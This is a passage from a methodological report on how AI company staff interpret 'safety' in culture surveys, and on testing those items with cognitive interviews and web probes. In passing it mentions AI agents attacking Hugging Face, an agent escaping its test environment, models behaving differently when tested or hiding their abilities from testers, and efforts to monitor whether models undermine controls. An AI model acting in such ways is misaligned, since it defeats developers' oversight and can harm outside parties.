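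Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from safety research, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". A third had never heard of, or had only heard of, the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values. That share was 58% for scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. It was 63% for instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival. It was 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser.

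The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" instrumental convergence, and people may repeat the mistake. In the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

Experts who don't know the technical terms may still have the misalignment reading in mind, because people can understand a danger without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, even though 63% barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", which refers to the argument behind that claim. Field suggests that scepticism about catastrophe may come largely from unfamiliarity with the research. However, familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (-0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, and the causation could run the other way, since people who already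 worry about catastrophe are more likely to read about it.

Replacing "safety" with "catastrophic risk" in a survey will not necessarily get everyone to think of the same thing. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think a risk deserves attention but gets too much of it. Some respondents may also have had different catastrophes in mind. In an optional comment on misconceptions about catastrophic risk, one respondent objected to the idea that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow harms to society, such as fake news, growing inequality and autonomous weapons. Another thought the most pressing risk was corporations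 using AI unethically.

One of Field's statements uses the word "safety": "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time." The three groups' answers to it can be compared with their answers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Average answer | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
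| Safety work slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were far more likely than safety researchers to call catastrophic risks overstated, but they rejected the complaint about safety work slightly more firmly. This would be a little surprising if everyone took "safety work" to mean research on catastrophic risks, but less so if engineers in industry were thinking of testing and filters, which few would call a waste of time. This explanation is uncertain because the groups are tiny, and a person may think a danger is exaggerated without resenting the people who study it. Asking respondents what they counted as safety work would have helped.

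### Nearly 4,000 worries

In June and July 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) analyses the 4,260 completed questionnaires. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

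No single worry dominated. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, ahead of misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%, which the researchers present as a corrective to its prominence in public debate. That figure depends partly on how they divided the categories, since they counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Together, the four come to at most 10.4%, because one answer could fall under several of them. This is about the same as malicious use, although merging other related categories would raise their totals too.

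They also put 1.6% of the answers, from about 60 people, in a category called "safety", which they defined as "unspecified fears about AI being unsafe". Their example is a respondent who wrote that AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across the board) was approaching "but we are not ready in terms of safety". The coders knew the debates well and had the respondent's own sentence, but still didn't assign the fear to anything more specific. An analyst who sees only a 4 on Item C has far less information.

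"Misuse" was similarly ambiguous. Karanam, the main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents who mentioned misuse described a specific case, so it was unclear who would misuse AI and whether they would intend harm. The researchers defined misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use and put deliberate harm in a separate category, "malicious use". But they illustrated misuse with an answer that AI "can be misused in the wrong hands", which could equally describe deliberate harm.

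People's main worry about AI can differ from what they take "safety" to mean. An engineer who tests models for deceptive behaviour might worry most about mass unemployment. She would answer the London team's question with "jobs", but Item C ("Leadership treats safety as a priority") would make her think of deceptive models. A colleague in customer support might fear human extinction most and still take Item B ("I feel free to raise safety concerns") to be about abusive chats, because that is what the company's safety inbox is for. The question was also about AI in general, so the answers include worries that hardly anyone would call safety concerns. For example, one per cent of answers expressed a fear that progress in AI might stall. Because the question was about a single worry, the 3.4% figure covers only people who gave existential risk as their main one, and many more may have it in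 mind when somebody says "safety".

O'Donovan and colleagues warn that respondents will have understood terms differently. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest worked in industry, government or the public sector. Karanam reports that the share who named existential risk was about the same in academia and industry. But "industry" in this survey means any firm whose staff publish AI papers, and frontier developers are only a small part of that group.

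The survey is also more than two years old, and what employees of the frontier companies say about safety has changed since then. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over the dangers of the technology. According to The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), one colleague wrote in a group chat that he had said in public what they had all been saying in private. The article draws on a dozen employees of several AI companies, nine of whom described how researchers had begun to question whether they could control their own systems after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) used "unsafe" in its headline to mean hard to control, and cited more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was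 widening dangerously fast.

These accounts cover the right companies, and they suggest that the misalignment reading is common in at least some of the research teams there. But reporters look for alarmed people, who are also more willing to talk to them. The accounts are little evidence of how a recruiter or a data centre engineer at the same company would read Item A. They also describe people's fears, which may differ from how those people read the word "safety".

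### "Safety, capability, or accuracy"

Some surveys of AI workers resemble Item B because they ask about speaking up, but their wording should be checked before the results are quoted. In October 2026, Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, announced that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern because speaking felt professionally risky. The headline of Mousicos (2026), *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, mentioned only safety.

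The 82% would include an engineer who noticed that a sales demo exaggerated what the product could do and said nothing, a colleague who kept quiet about a wrong accuracy figure, and somebody who suspected that a model was hiding its abilities from testers but didn't say so. The item doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the share who stayed silent about safety, in any sense of the word, could be anywhere from almost none to 82%. The item also specifies a motive for staying silent, so a person who kept quiet because the meeting had run over would have to answer no.

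A few paragraphs later, Mousicos writes that safety "remains a top concern" and cites the 72% of respondents who said they would support a pause on AI capability. Earlier, "safety" could include a wrong figure in a demo, but here it means something that could justify halting development. Readers would probably not notice the change. The poll is useful here only as an example of wording, because its percentages don't show how often staff at frontier labs keep quiet.

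The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), an independent non-profit that works on protections for employees in AI, runs a survey aimed much more directly at AI lab employees. It opened the survey to anyone employed by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. AIWI developed the questions with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved them. The core part takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten. Every question is optional, including the one about which company the respondent works for.

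AIWI lists four topics for its survey: awareness of concerns that could be raised, barriers to speaking up, how concerns are evaluated, and channels for disclosure. Its public description of the survey does not define "concern", which could cover a dangerous model, stolen weights, a false statement to investors or a manager who bullies people. This breadth may help a group that wants to know whether employees can report wrongdoing at all, since the same channels and protections serve most of these cases. It would be a serious weakness if someone used the answers to judge how a company handles catastrophic risk. The questionnaire itself may be more precise than the description.

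AIWI plans to publish a report but does not seem to have done so yet. It promises not to compare or rank companies. This makes differences in how employees understand "safety" matter less, because they mainly distort comparisons. The promise also gives employees one less reason to make their employer look good.

AIWI's survey includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer, so that it can screen out impostors. These questions check who the respondents are, not how they understood the survey items, although AIWI's heading for them, "cognitive validation", could suggest otherwise. AIWI also invites employees to book private interviews, which would be a good opportunity to ask how they understood the items.

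### Counting the safety staff

The same ambiguity affects figures that don't come from questionnaires. In 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, whose piece appeared in Mint, tried to find out how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies would not give figures, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a London firm that gathers business data from the web. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people who worked full-time on making AI safe and trustworthy, a little over 3% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees.

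Glass.ai defined safety work to include aligning models with human values, keeping systems secure, and trying to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also counted some people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and outsiders who take part in schemes that pay for reports of software flaws.

Anthropic objected to its share of the total, 119. It said that safety was part of all its key teams' work, "not siloed into one function", and that the figure "materially understates" how many of its people reduce risks from advanced AI in their day jobs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also considered their numbers too low, but none of the three companies gave an alternative figure.

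Glass.ai and Anthropic may both be right by their own definitions. Glass.ai looked for people whose public profiles connect them with safety. Anthropic counts everyone whose job reduces a certain kind of risk, which could include an engineer who secures the servers and a lawyer who drafts the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A company also has an interest in the wider definition, since it makes the number bigger. Mint's readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from people the search missed and how much from the difference in definitions.

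The dispute matters for surveys because it concerns the employees who would fill them in. If Anthropic describes its staff correctly, many employees whom outsiders wouldn't call safety staff see their ordinary work as safety work. They may therefore answer Item A with their own team's launches in mind, though only they could confirm this.

### How close each source comes

The most direct evidence would come from employees of frontier AI developers who answer safety culture survey questions and explain what they took "safety" to mean. A source can come close to this by covering similar people, asking a similar question, or both.

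| Source | People | Question | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIWI | Close: staff of six frontier developers | Fairly close: raising concerns | Nearest, but no results yet |
| Gao and colleagues | Fairly distant: developers who use others' models | Close: what "AI safety" brings to mind | Best evidence on the word, weakened by the steering |
| The Irish Times and Mills | Close, but probably the most worried | Distant: fears about AI | Useful for recent changes in how staff talk |
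| Field | Distant: mostly academics | Distant: knowledge and beliefs | Weak, apart from a few written comments |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Distant: mostly academics, in 2024 | Distant: greatest worry about AI | Weak on readings despite its size |
| Glass.ai's count in Mint | Close: staff of four frontier developers | None: nobody asked them anything | Shows only that outsiders and companies disagree |
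| Movchan Agency's poll in Mousicos | Uncertain: "AI workers" | Fairly close: silence in meetings | Example of wording only |

Survey designers can use these sources to list the meanings of "safety" that respondents may have in mind, including some the designers would not have thought of, such as secure storage or unethical corporations. The sources don't show how common each meaning is at a particular company. For instance, the 13 of 16 developers who raised harmful output work for different organisations on different products, and the interviewers had narrowed the subject.

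At least one interviewer already has the access that the missing study would need. According to Qureshi, she has had a series of long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs, which she calls "AI ethnographies". When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost none of them had any. Researchers who speak that openly would probably also be willing to answer Item A and explain what they had in mind, but somebody would still have to find the salespeople, moderators and infrastructure engineers who fill in the same survey.

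## Interviewing staff about how they understood a question

Statistical agencies and health researchers often test draft questionnaires with cognitive interviews. At an AI company, 30 to 40 minutes is probably enough to cover Items A, B and C with one employee. The interviewer should know the intended meaning of each item but keep it from the respondent, who might otherwise try to match it.

### Choosing whom to interview

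The best available guess is that people read "safety" differently because their daily work differs, so the survey's designers should list the company's teams and interview people in each. At a mid-sized AI company, the list might include content policy, infrastructure, misuse investigations, alignment research, sales, customer support and recruitment. Role and time at the company matter too. A manager who sits in on launch meetings remembers different events from an engineer two levels below, and someone who joined last month from a bank may still use "safety" as the bank did.

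Within each team, the designers should draw names at random from the staff list. Volunteers are likely to have strong opinions about safety, and a manager asked to nominate someone will probably choose a person who speaks well about the team. The designers should exclude anyone who helped write the survey, because that person already knows what it is supposed to mean. They should also save some names for testing a revised version of Item A, because an employee who has spent half an hour discussing "safety" cannot come to it fresh.

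### Thinking aloud or answering probes

To learn what people have in mind, interviewers can ask them to think aloud, saying whatever passes through their heads as they answer. The interviewer says little more than "keep talking", and so has hardly any chance to influence them. Most people find this odd at first, so interviewers usually begin with an exercise, such as counting out loud the windows in their home. Thinking aloud works well for questions that take several steps to answer, but less well for Item A, because many people will say "Yes, I'd agree with that" within two seconds, which reveals nothing about what "safety" meant to them.

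The alternative is to probe, which means asking follow-up questions about how the respondent understood an item. If interviewers probe straight after Item A, the respondent's memory is fresh, but the conversation affects later answers. An employee who has just explained that safety means working filters will probably keep to that meaning for Items B and C, and will answer them more carefully than someone filling in the survey alone. If interviewers wait until the end of a forty-item questionnaire, probing doesn't affect the answers, but the respondent may have forgotten what they were thinking and make up a plausible account.

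With only three items, the respondent can answer them all without interruption before the interviewer goes back to Item A. In a longer survey, the interviewer can pause after each group of related items. Thinking aloud is still worth trying in the first few interviews, when it may reveal meanings the design team had not considered.

### Wording the probes

A probe is neutral if it doesn't suggest an answer. "Were you thinking of catastrophic risks?" is not neutral, because an employee who was thinking of crashes might say yes to seem serious.

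| What the interviewer wants to learn | Neutral probe | Leading probe |
|---|---|---|
| What the respondent remembered | "What, if anything, came to mind as you answered?" | "Were you thinking of the March launch?" |
| Why it counts as safety | "What makes that a matter of safety for you?" | "Was that a safety problem because the model was out of control?" |
| What the word meant | "What did you take 'safety' to mean here?" | "Did you include catastrophic risks?" |
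| How they chose the option | "How did you arrive at 'agree'?" | "Why didn't you strongly agree?" |

The interviewer should ask about events before asking for a definition, because a request for a definition will probably get a broad, respectable answer. Asking what, if anything, came to mind lets respondents admit that nothing did. If someone says "not really", the interviewer should write it down and move on. It also matters to ask why an event counts as safety, because people can remember the same event, such as an agent's escape from its test environment, for different reasons.

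After the open questions, the interviewer can describe the four hard cases (the wrong drug dose, the jailbreak, the racist output and the escaped agent) and ask which would count as safety for Item A. The interviewer should record these answers separately, because the participants didn't come up with the examples themselves. Gao and colleagues kept their participants to technical faults, but an interviewer who wants to know what people mean by "safety" should let them raise other subjects.

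An interviewer's small reactions can also lead a respondent. If the interviewer says "good" after an answer about dangerous models and nothing after one about outages, the respondent will soon notice. If a respondent asks what the survey means by safety, the interviewer can say "whatever it means to you", and should write down that the respondent asked.

### Item A with four employees

The four people below, their company and its March launch are fictional. Each person answered Item A, "Safety is never sacrificed to get a launch out on time", on the scale from 1 to 5, and then replied to the probe about what came to mind.

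| Invented respondent | Score | Invented reply | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content policy analyst | 4 | "We held the March launch for nine days because the filters were missing slurs in Portuguese. Nobody argued." | Content moderation |
| Infrastructure engineer | 2 | "We shipped in March with a memory leak we knew about. Customers had two outages in the first week." | Reliability |
| Misuse specialist | 4 | "The tests for help with biological weapons overran and we got the extra week. A phishing test was cut short, but that was minor." | Misuse |
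| Alignment researcher | 2 | "The model acted differently when it could tell we were testing it. Staff were using it before we knew why." | Misalignment |

The analyst and the misuse specialist both chose 4, and the engineer and the researcher both chose 2, for an average of 3, which nobody chose. The analyst was thinking of slurs and the specialist of biological weapons. If the company halved its misuse testing next year, the specialist's score would presumably fall and the analyst's wouldn't. Fixing the memory leak might raise the engineer's score to 4 without changing the researcher's.

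If the company wants Item A to measure how it handles danger from misaligned systems, only the researcher answered the intended question. To find out what the others would have said, the interviewer can explain the intended meaning at the end of the interview and ask them to answer again. The analyst might reply, "I've no idea, I'm not in those meetings." That would be a second finding, because the scale has no "don't know" option and the analyst has to guess or choose the midpoint.

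Other words in the question also caused trouble. The misuse specialist knew of a shortened test and still agreed, so they took "never" to mean something like "hardly ever". Under the designers' note on the intended reading, one known exception is reason to disagree. The researcher counted the first use by staff as a launch, in line with the note, while the analyst and the engineer seem to have thought only of the public release.

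Even the researcher's answer doesn't fit the note perfectly. The note defines "sacrificed" as skipping, shortening or overruling a planned test or safeguard to keep to a date, but the researcher described an investigation that nobody had planned, because nobody had expected the model to behave that way. The designers would have to decide whether going ahead without that investigation counts as sacrificing safety. They would probably want it to, in which case they should change the note.

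### Recording and coding the answers

Audio is the best record if the respondent agrees to be recorded. Otherwise a second person can take notes as close to word for word as possible. The interviewer should write down the score before any discussion, and mark which remarks came before a probe and which came after. A remark like "I was thinking of the filters" is stronger evidence when it is the first thing someone says than when it follows three questions about what safety means.

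Coding means assigning each answer to a category so that the designers can count the answers. The categories are the four readings, plus security, fairness, psychological safety, "other", "unclear" and "no particular meaning". An answer may need more than one code. P14, the developer in Gao and colleagues' study who listed jailbreaks, bugs, racist output and hallucinations, would get at least three. The code depends on why the respondent thinks an event is a safety matter. For example, an engineer who mentions the escaped agent because the shut-off failed gets the reliability code.

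Two people should code the answers separately, without seeing the respondent's job title or score. A coder who knows the respondent is an alignment researcher will tend to interpret a vague remark about "the model doing strange things" as being about misalignment.

Suppose the coders judge 30 answers on whether each shows the misalignment reading. Both say yes to 8 and no to 16. One coder alone says yes to 4 more, and the other alone says yes to 2. They agree on 24 of the 30, or 80%. But two people who say no most of the time will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

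kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

One coder said yes to 12 of the 30 answers (0.40) and the other to 10 (0.33). By chance they would both say yes 0.40 × 0.33 = 0.13 of the time and both say no 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40 of the time, for a total of 0.53. They actually agreed 0.80 of the time, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.57. By a common rule of thumb, a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is moderate, but 0.57 is too low if the company will base decisions on the counts.

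The coders should then go through the six answers they disagreed about. One may have counted every mention of an agent as misalignment, while the other required some sign that the model had pursued a goal of its own. They should agree on a rule, write it down, and code the answers again. The designers should report the first kappa as well as the later one, because agreement after a long discussion mostly reflects that discussion.

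### Revising the item and interviewing again

The designers then change the wording and test it on people who haven't seen the earlier version. They might try "Planned tests for dangerous behaviour by a model are never cut short to meet a launch date." This would probably stop another infrastructure engineer from thinking of memory leaks. But a misuse specialist may take "dangerous behaviour by a model" to include giving a criminal useful advice, and the word "planned" leaves out the researcher's complaint.

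A second round of interviews often reveals problems with a question that were hidden in the first. While half the respondents were thinking of outages, nobody could tell whether they would understand "dangerous behaviour". Two or three rounds are usual, so the designers should budget for them from the start and leave some staff out of the first sample so they can be interviewed later.

### How many interviews each team needs

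Suppose a share *p* of a team interprets a question in a certain way. Each randomly chosen member has a 1 − *p* chance of not sharing that interpretation, so the chance that none of *n* members shares it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of the team with the reading | 5 interviews | 10 interviews | 22 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |
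| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 90% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 68% |

Five interviews will nearly always reveal an interpretation that half the team holds, but about one time in three they will miss one held by a fifth of the team. The family support scale that Padilla and Benítez discuss was tested in 21 interviews, which showed that respondents counted relatives outside the household and even friends as family. That many interviews would have an 89% chance of revealing an interpretation held by one person in ten.

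The count applies to each team separately because *p* differs between teams. If ten interviews are spread over five teams, two in each, and a fifth of the infrastructure team takes "safety" to mean network security, the two interviews there have only a 36% chance of finding that reading. The other eight don't help if nobody in the other teams reads the word that way. A company that wants to compare five teams, with an 89% chance of finding a reading held by a fifth of any given team, needs ten interviews in each, or fifty altogether. A single company-wide score needs fewer, provided that the designers care only about readings that are common across the company.

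The formula assumes a large team. In a team of ten where two people read the question a certain way, five interviews have a 78% chance of including at least one of them, rather than the formula's 67%, because the interviewer never picks the same person twice. The formula also assumes that an interview always reveals how the person read the question. If interviews do so only 80% of the time, the chance that ten interviews will reveal a reading held by a fifth of the team drops from 89% to about 83%.

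Hearing an interpretation in interviews is weak evidence of how common it is. If two of ten people interviewed from a large team hold it, the true share in that team could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. Estimating shares takes much less work with written probes in the survey.

In *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting* (2011), Johnny Blair and Frederick Conrad drew samples of various sizes from a set of 90 cognitive interviews. Small samples missed many of the problems that larger ones revealed, including some that would have seriously distorted the survey's results. Testing a questionnaire with only a handful of interviews, as is often done, is therefore hard to defend, although five interviews are far better than none.

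### Whether people can report what they were thinking

Critics of the method doubt that people know why they answer as they do. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the pair on the far right by almost four to one. None mentioned its position, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered. The content policy analyst may likewise have chosen 4 because she likes her manager, or because she agrees with most statements, and remembered the filters only when the interviewer asked for a reason.

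The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report what they were just thinking much better than they can explain what caused their behaviour. Answers to "What came to mind?" therefore deserve more trust than answers to "How did you arrive at 'agree'?", which may be unreliable because they require people to explain a cause. Survey designers mostly need to know what people were thinking. If an analyst was thinking of filters when she chose 4, she wasn't answering a question about misaligned systems, whatever her reason for choosing that number.

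This reply doesn't help with people who had nothing in mind. Somebody rushing through forty items may agree with Item A without giving "safety" any meaning, and work one out only when an interviewer asks, so that the interview creates the reading it was meant to record. Interviewers can't rule this out in a particular case, but they should accept "I didn't really think about it" as an answer and give it its own code. If a third of respondents say this, the designers have learned that the item measures something like general goodwill towards the company.

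Critics also object that probing creates the problems it is meant to find, and the evidence partly supports them. Conrad and Blair, in *Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews* (2009), told some interviewers to probe only about things the respondent had already mentioned, and let others probe whenever they thought it appropriate. The restricted interviewers found fewer problems, but judges who listened to the interviews agreed more often about whether those problems were real, though agreement was surprisingly low overall. Interviewers who probed beyond what respondents had said tended to see problems where most judges saw none.

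*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) pooled 94 studies that compared people who spoke their thoughts aloud with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud made no measurable difference to how well people did their tasks, but having to explain their thinking did. The tasks were mostly puzzles and tests rather than attitude questions, so the result applies only roughly to Item A.

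Interviewers can keep the risk of false alarms fairly low for that item by asking staff what came to mind when they read it. The designer can then find problems by comparing the replies with the intended reading. If interviewers instead ask "Was anything unclear?", people who want to be helpful will offer complaints.

There is limited but encouraging evidence that findings from cognitive interviews hold up in real surveys. In 1997, Gordon Willis and Susan Schechter reported that they had used these interviews to predict how different versions of health questions would change people's answers, then compared the versions in larger surveys. Most of the predictions came true. Together with the low agreement that Conrad and Blair found, this suggests that survey designers can trust a misreading that several respondents describe without prompting, but should check one that a single interviewer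 heard once after many probes. A company can also run a small replication by having two interviewers work separately with different members of the same teams, then checking whether both report the same interpretations.

### Confidentiality and fear at an AI company

Most practical advice on cognitive interviewing comes from surveys of the general public, who risk little by explaining what they meant by "family". Employees may risk more by explaining an answer to Item A, because they are describing how their employer handled a launch, perhaps of a model the public doesn't know about.

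The interviewer can avoid much confidential material by asking for the kind of event rather than its details. An answer such as "a test for dangerous behaviour, before a launch this spring" is enough to code. Before the first interview, the company should also tell employees in writing that they may discuss such events with the interviewer and what to leave out. Without this notice, cautious employees will say nothing specific, and others will risk disclosing confidential material, perhaps without noticing.

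It is harder to keep interviewees anonymous on small teams. If an alignment team has eight members, the interviewer will want to speak to all of them, and a report that "one member of the team thinks the March tests were inadequate" may identify the speaker to everybody who works there. The report can list each team's interpretations of the question without giving scores, and quote employees without naming their teams. Management doesn't need to know who took part, so an interviewer from outside the company can keep the list of names and destroy it after the last round.

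No interviewer can promise complete secrecy, however. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its outside assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. Recordings of employees explaining their answers to Item A would be obvious evidence in such a case. A company in litigation may also have a duty to keep records it would normally delete. The consent form should say that a court might order the company to hand over the notes, and a lawyer should read the form before it is used.

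Fear also affects which readings of the question employees report. An employee who thought of a shortened test for deceptive behaviour may talk about content filters instead because they are a more comfortable subject. The interviewer will then record the content moderation reading, and the notes will show no sign of the error. Interviews in a frightened company will therefore tend to make the harmless readings look more common than they are. If anonymous written answers mention dangerous models much more often than the interviews do, fear is a likely reason.

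### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni studied misalignment and whether people can follow a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem.

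In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press about models that would be harder to monitor. Korbak says he followed the company's policies at the time, during an investigation for which OpenAI was still writing the rules. Balesni was working with people outside OpenAI on an agreement between companies to keep models monitorable. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

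Wang's case concerned an executive's email. She says that OpenAI gave her access to the inbox for recruitment, and that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. Her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI replied on 9 October with a statement that Financial Express reprinted. It said an internal investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a serious breach of trust beyond what their letter described. The company said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. It didn't say what the further breach was, because it generally keeps individual employment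 matters private.

An outsider can't settle this. OpenAI has evidence it hasn't published, and the researchers have given a detailed account but are defending their own conduct. Both sides could be partly right, since a company may enforce a real rule about information without meaning to punish criticism and still frighten its critics.

For someone planning interviews, what the remaining staff believe matters more than who was right in the dispute. Korbak and colleagues write that their former colleagues have become "afraid to speak" and no longer know where the line is. This is second-hand evidence from people with a grievance, but such fear is a plausible effect of three sudden dismissals. Because the dispute is about sharing information with outsiders, employees who fully believe OpenAI's assurance that they may raise concerns could still refuse to tell an outside interviewer which launch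 they had in mind for Item A. They would need clear written permission to take part, since a promise not to retaliate for criticism doesn't cover passing on information about the company's work.

### What outside assessors may discuss with employees

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Their task is to assess models, safeguards and monitoring, and none of them has announced a study of safety culture. But they are outsiders working inside the company with its permission, so the terms they work under are a good guide to what an auditor with a staff survey might be offered.

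According to the passage that ITPro quotes, depending on what they need, OpenAI's assessors may receive "discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work", along with documents, data and models. The most detailed published arrangement is in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which describes a team of six who will spend four months within OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which staff they can speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but other accounts of the terms are similar.

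Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told the broadcaster that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally.

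*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The other assessors seem to have less contact with staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists models, evaluations, transcripts and safety documentation among what its staff may examine over six weeks, but doesn't mention interviews. It calls this access "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones reports, however, that Transluce may deal with researchers whom OpenAI has approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors appeared to be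 allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. In her view, employees "help you find your blind spots".

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it falls short of Altman's promise. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo considers its access too limited for a credible embedded assessment. OpenAI says there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

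These rules would defeat a cognitive interview study, though they may work for someone who mainly wants an engineer to explain a training log. The formula for the number of interviews assumes a random draw. If OpenAI approved only alignment researchers, an assessor could interview all of them and never learn how a recruiter or a data centre engineer understands the question. An employee who wasn't on the list and wanted to explain a critical answer to Item A would have to accept that the company would find out they had approached the assessor.

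The attestation rule fits this kind of evidence worst. OpenAI can confirm that a test took place on a certain date, but it cannot confirm that an infrastructure engineer was thinking of outages when she chose 2. The assessor could not easily establish this independently either, because the evidence is what she said.

An auditor planning such interviews should therefore agree on different terms before starting. The auditor would need the staff list to draw names from, and the right to keep those names from the company. The company could still check the report for confidential details, but it shouldn't have to confirm what employees said they meant. Apollo's right to publicly describe the conditions of its work is worth copying, since readers who know that the company chose the interviewees can take that into account when judging the findings.

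## Checking how questions are read across a whole workforce

Interviews can show that some salespeople take "safety" to mean a product without bugs, but not whether a tenth of the sales team reads it that way or most of it does. Estimating the share in each team requires asking many more people the same question in the same words, either everyone on the team or a random sample. It also requires a fixed rule for sorting answers by interpretation, so that a difference between two teams doesn't come from how coders sorted the answers. A safety culture survey already goes to all staff, so it is the easiest place to ask the question.

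### Probes inside the questionnaire

Web probing adds written probes to an online survey. After an employee answers Item A ("Safety is never sacrificed to get a launch out on time"), she sees a question on the next page about what she was thinking. *Testing the Validity of Gender Ideology Items by Implementing Probing Questions* describes a trial in which 1,023 members of German online panels explained the answer they had just chosen. The researchers used the web because interview samples are usually too small to give meaningful counts or reveal much about small subgroups.

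An open probe comes with an empty text box: "What did you have in mind when you read 'safety'?" A closed probe lists the possible answers. For Item A, it might ask "What did you take 'safety' to mean in the last question?" and offer these options in random order:

- keeping offensive, illegal or harmful content out of what our models produce
- our products working correctly, without errors, outages or data leaks
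- stopping people from using our models to do harm
- preventing catastrophe from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend
- protecting our systems and data from attackers
- something else (please describe)
- nothing in particular

*Response Burden and Response Quality in Web Probing* (Hadler, 2025) reviews earlier research which found that open probes bring in a wider variety of themes and more detail than lists do. More people skip open probes, though, and on average respondents type fewer themes than they would tick on a list. The extra ticks are hard to interpret because some come from people who had the thought but wouldn't have bothered to type it, while others may come from people who got the idea from the list. For example, an engineer who was thinking of crashes may see "preventing catastrophe" on the list and tick that too, because it is obviously important.

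Designers can get round this by asking the open question first and the closed one on the next page, without letting respondents go back. If somebody types "the outage in March" and then ticks four boxes, the typed answer better reflects what came to mind. The options on the list should come from the interviews, in words that staff use.

### Where the probe goes

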